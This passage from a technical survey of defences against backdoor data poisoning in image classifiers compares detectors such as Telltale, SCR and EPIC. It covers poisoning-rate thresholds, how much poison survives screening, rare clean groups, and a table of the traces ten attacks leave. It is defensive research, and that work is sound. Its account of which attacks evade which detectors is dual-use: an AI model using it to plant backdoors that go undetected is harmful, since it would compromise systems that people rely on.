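The rule that ignores large clusters shows why a detector can work at one poisoning rate and fail at another. If the target class originally makes up a share q of the data, and the attacker relabels a share p of the whole set from other classes, the poisoned share of the target class is

p / (q + p)

This exceeds 35% once p is more than 0.54q. In CIFAR-10, where q is 10%, the limit on p is 5.4% of the whole set, so a rate of 5% falls just below it. At 10%, the clustering detector flagged nothing, although the attack succeeded 97% of the time. With 100 equal classes, the limit is 0.54%.

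The poisoning rate also affects tests that inspect a trained network instead of its data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that one such test, MM-BD, detected 98% of networks with a warp backdoor and 66% of those with a BPP backdoor when 10% of the data was poisoned. Its detection rates were much lower in the paper's main experiments, which poisoned less of the data. The paper adds that the original evaluations of such methods used much higher poisoning rates, so their published figures may be too optimistic for a rare trigger.

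Gao and colleagues argue that most detectors for training sets depend on the poisoning rate, on clean data or on both. Telltale, which depends on neither, found 98.3% of patched images at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 99.5% at 5%. Gao and colleagues also tested Narcissus, an attack with correct labels, on CIFAR-10 with 25 images poisoned, or 0.05% of the set. Telltale found about 96% of the poisoned images and ASSET found 91%, but confusion training found only 12%.

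Access to clean images does not guarantee good results. Yang and colleagues gave six other detectors as many clean images as they gave SCR, but on CIFAR-10 the six found only 40% to 83% of the poisoned images on average. FLARE, which uses no clean images, found 41%. Yang and colleagues did not test Telltale, so their results do not show how it compares with SCR.

Most of these tests use classes of equal size. *RPP* (2026) reports that when class sizes are unequal, attacks succeed with less poison, while existing detectors miss more of it and raise more false alarms. Rules that compare classes need particular care on such data because estimates for small classes are noisier.

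### How much poison can remain

In the first example, about 50 of the 500 poisoned images escape detection. They may still plant a backdoor, depending on the trigger. The 57 images that remained in one test by Tran and colleagues were too few to do so, but the 25 Narcissus images gave an attack success rate of 98%.

*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) also reports effective attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 to 50 images, where earlier methods of the same type usually needed several hundred. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to match related inputs such as photographs and their captions, can be vulnerable at even lower rates. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that one poisoned example in 10,000 was enough for a 50% attack success rate against classifiers built this way.

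Therefore, no single number of remaining poisoned images is safe in every case. To reduce 500 poisoned images to fewer than 25, a detector has to find more than 95% of them.

The poisoned images that a detector misses may be less dangerous than average. Gao and colleagues examined 67 warped images that Telltale had missed and found that the backdoored network did not assign 40 of them to the target class. They conclude that these 40 had no backdoor effect. But the network did assign the other 27 to the target class, and its response to an image does not directly measure how much that image contributed to training.

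### Retraining and checking the result

After removing the suspected images, the defender should train a new network from scratch, because the old one has learned the trigger. If the defender has recovered a candidate trigger, the most direct check is to paste it onto clean test images and see whether its success rate has fallen to about the rate for a network trained on trusted data.

Training a second network after removing the same number of images from each class at random shows whether the choice of images mattered. It clearly did when Yang and colleagues made this comparison for SCR.

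Checking one retrained network may not be enough, because a backdoor that is weak in one run could be much stronger in another. When Tajalli and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the set poisoned by a warp, changing only the random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The defender should therefore repeat the check with several seeds.

Running the detector again on the remaining images can reveal poison that a larger group had hidden. But a rule that removes a fixed share of the images will remove more on every run, so the defender needs a stopping rule based on clean references or the retrained network's behaviour.

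*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) notes that a list of suspect images can be used by cleaning methods other than deletion, but it leaves comparing these methods to future work.

### Rare but legitimate images

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 clean birds are penguins on ice. They form a small group with its own average, so they add variance to the features just as a group of poisoned images does, and the two kinds of group can't be told apart from a singular value.

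Clean references may not help, because a defender who picks 30 birds at random has about a 55% chance of picking no penguins. If the sample has none, the penguins' residuals in SCR could share a shift.

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem with EPIC, a defence that removes images whose training gradients are isolated from the rest. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 photographs of land birds and water birds, and its rarest group is water birds photographed on land. EPIC removed images in that group at about the same rate as poisoned images.

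The study compared the ordinary EPIC defence with a version that was prevented from removing rare groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the ordinary defence reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group from 54.8% to 40.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. On Waterbirds, the drops were between 3 and 7 percentage points, but these are less certain because the results varied considerably over three runs. EPIC does not use the SVD, but any method that treats unusual images as suspicious also risks removing rare groups.

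Removing some wrongly flagged clean images may do little harm. Telltale wrongly flagged 217 clean images in its tests with two faint triggers, and the trained network had misclassified 59% of them. Gao and colleagues regard such images as similar to noise. But networks also misclassify rare groups more often, so a defender should look at these images before deleting them. Averaging them can help distinguish a rare group, such as penguins, from images that share a fixed stamp. After retraining, the defender should check accuracy by class and, where possible, by groups within each class.

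### Where attacks leave traces

An attack can be hard to detect in one representation and obvious in another. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in pixels, features and network weights. They used four data sets and tested 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate. For the weights, they measured how strongly individual channels can affect later layers and how much the trigger changes the channels' activity.

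The table shows the average size of each attack's trace relative to the others on the same data set, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest.

| Attack | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch (features overlap with clean ones) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
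| Adap-Blend (features overlap with clean ones) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus (optimised pattern, correct labels) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond (optimised pattern, correct labels) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST (style filter) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA (direct change to the model) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack had the smallest trace in the pixels but one of the largest in the weights. Within each data set, the rank correlation averaged −0.09 between pixel and feature measures and −0.28 between pixel and weight measures. The −0.28 figure is uncertain because resampling the ten attacks gives a range that includes zero for the corresponding correlation across all data sets. Feature and weight measures agreed somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.42.

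Pixel measures also disagree with one another on small patches, which rank low by total change but high by largest change.

These results suggest pairing a pixel test with a feature test. Nine of the ten attacks score at least 0.56 in one of those two columns. Adding a test of the weights raises the highest score for only two attacks, from 0.56 to 0.69 for WaNet and from 0.67 to 0.70 for BppAttack. Grond scores no higher than 0.42 in any column. DFBA needs no poisoned data, so screening the training images could not detect it.

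The two kinds of test complement each other. The DCT detector can catch a patch that appears in only ten images, which is too few to form a clear group in the features. SCR can find the warps that the DCT detector mostly misses.

The scores in the table are not detection rates. In one test, the DCT detector found every patched image, even though patches score only 0.37 in the pixels. Nearly all the measures also require clean data and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a defender does not have.

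### Reading a clean result

A weak trace may mean only that the attack failed. In a vision transformer, BppAttack succeeded 3.5% of the time, and the separation between triggered and clean features was 0.02 on one measure. For a patch that always worked in the same type of network, the separation was 2.72. But some successful attacks also leave weak traces. When Tajalli and colleagues trained 15 networks with Adap-Patch, 13 had attack success rates of at least 80%. In all 15, the triggered and clean images formed less distinct clusters than in any of 28 networks with other backdoors.

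A clean result should reassure a defender more when the test is good at catching the likely attacks. Suppose one in ten data sets from a source is poisoned, and a test passes 95% of clean sets. If the test catches 80% of poisoned sets, a pass reduces the chance of poison from 10% to 2.3%. If the attacker used a trigger that the test catches only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 9.5%.

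The defender can measure a test's sensitivity by adding a known pattern to copies of the data and running the whole procedure on each copy, including training. Varying the number of marked images shows roughly how few the test can detect. If the test detects the pattern in ten out of ten copies with a given number of marked images, its true miss rate at that number could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The result applies only to similar patterns, so a test that reliably finds white squares may miss every warp.

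A clean result is weaker evidence that the images contain no triggers if the attacker knows which detector the defender uses. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) found that common anomaly detectors, including one based on the SVD, caught all the existing poisoning attacks it tested, but that three new attacks it presented evaded them. The new attacks were designed to reduce a model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, but a defender who tests a detector only on older triggers could similarly overestimate it.
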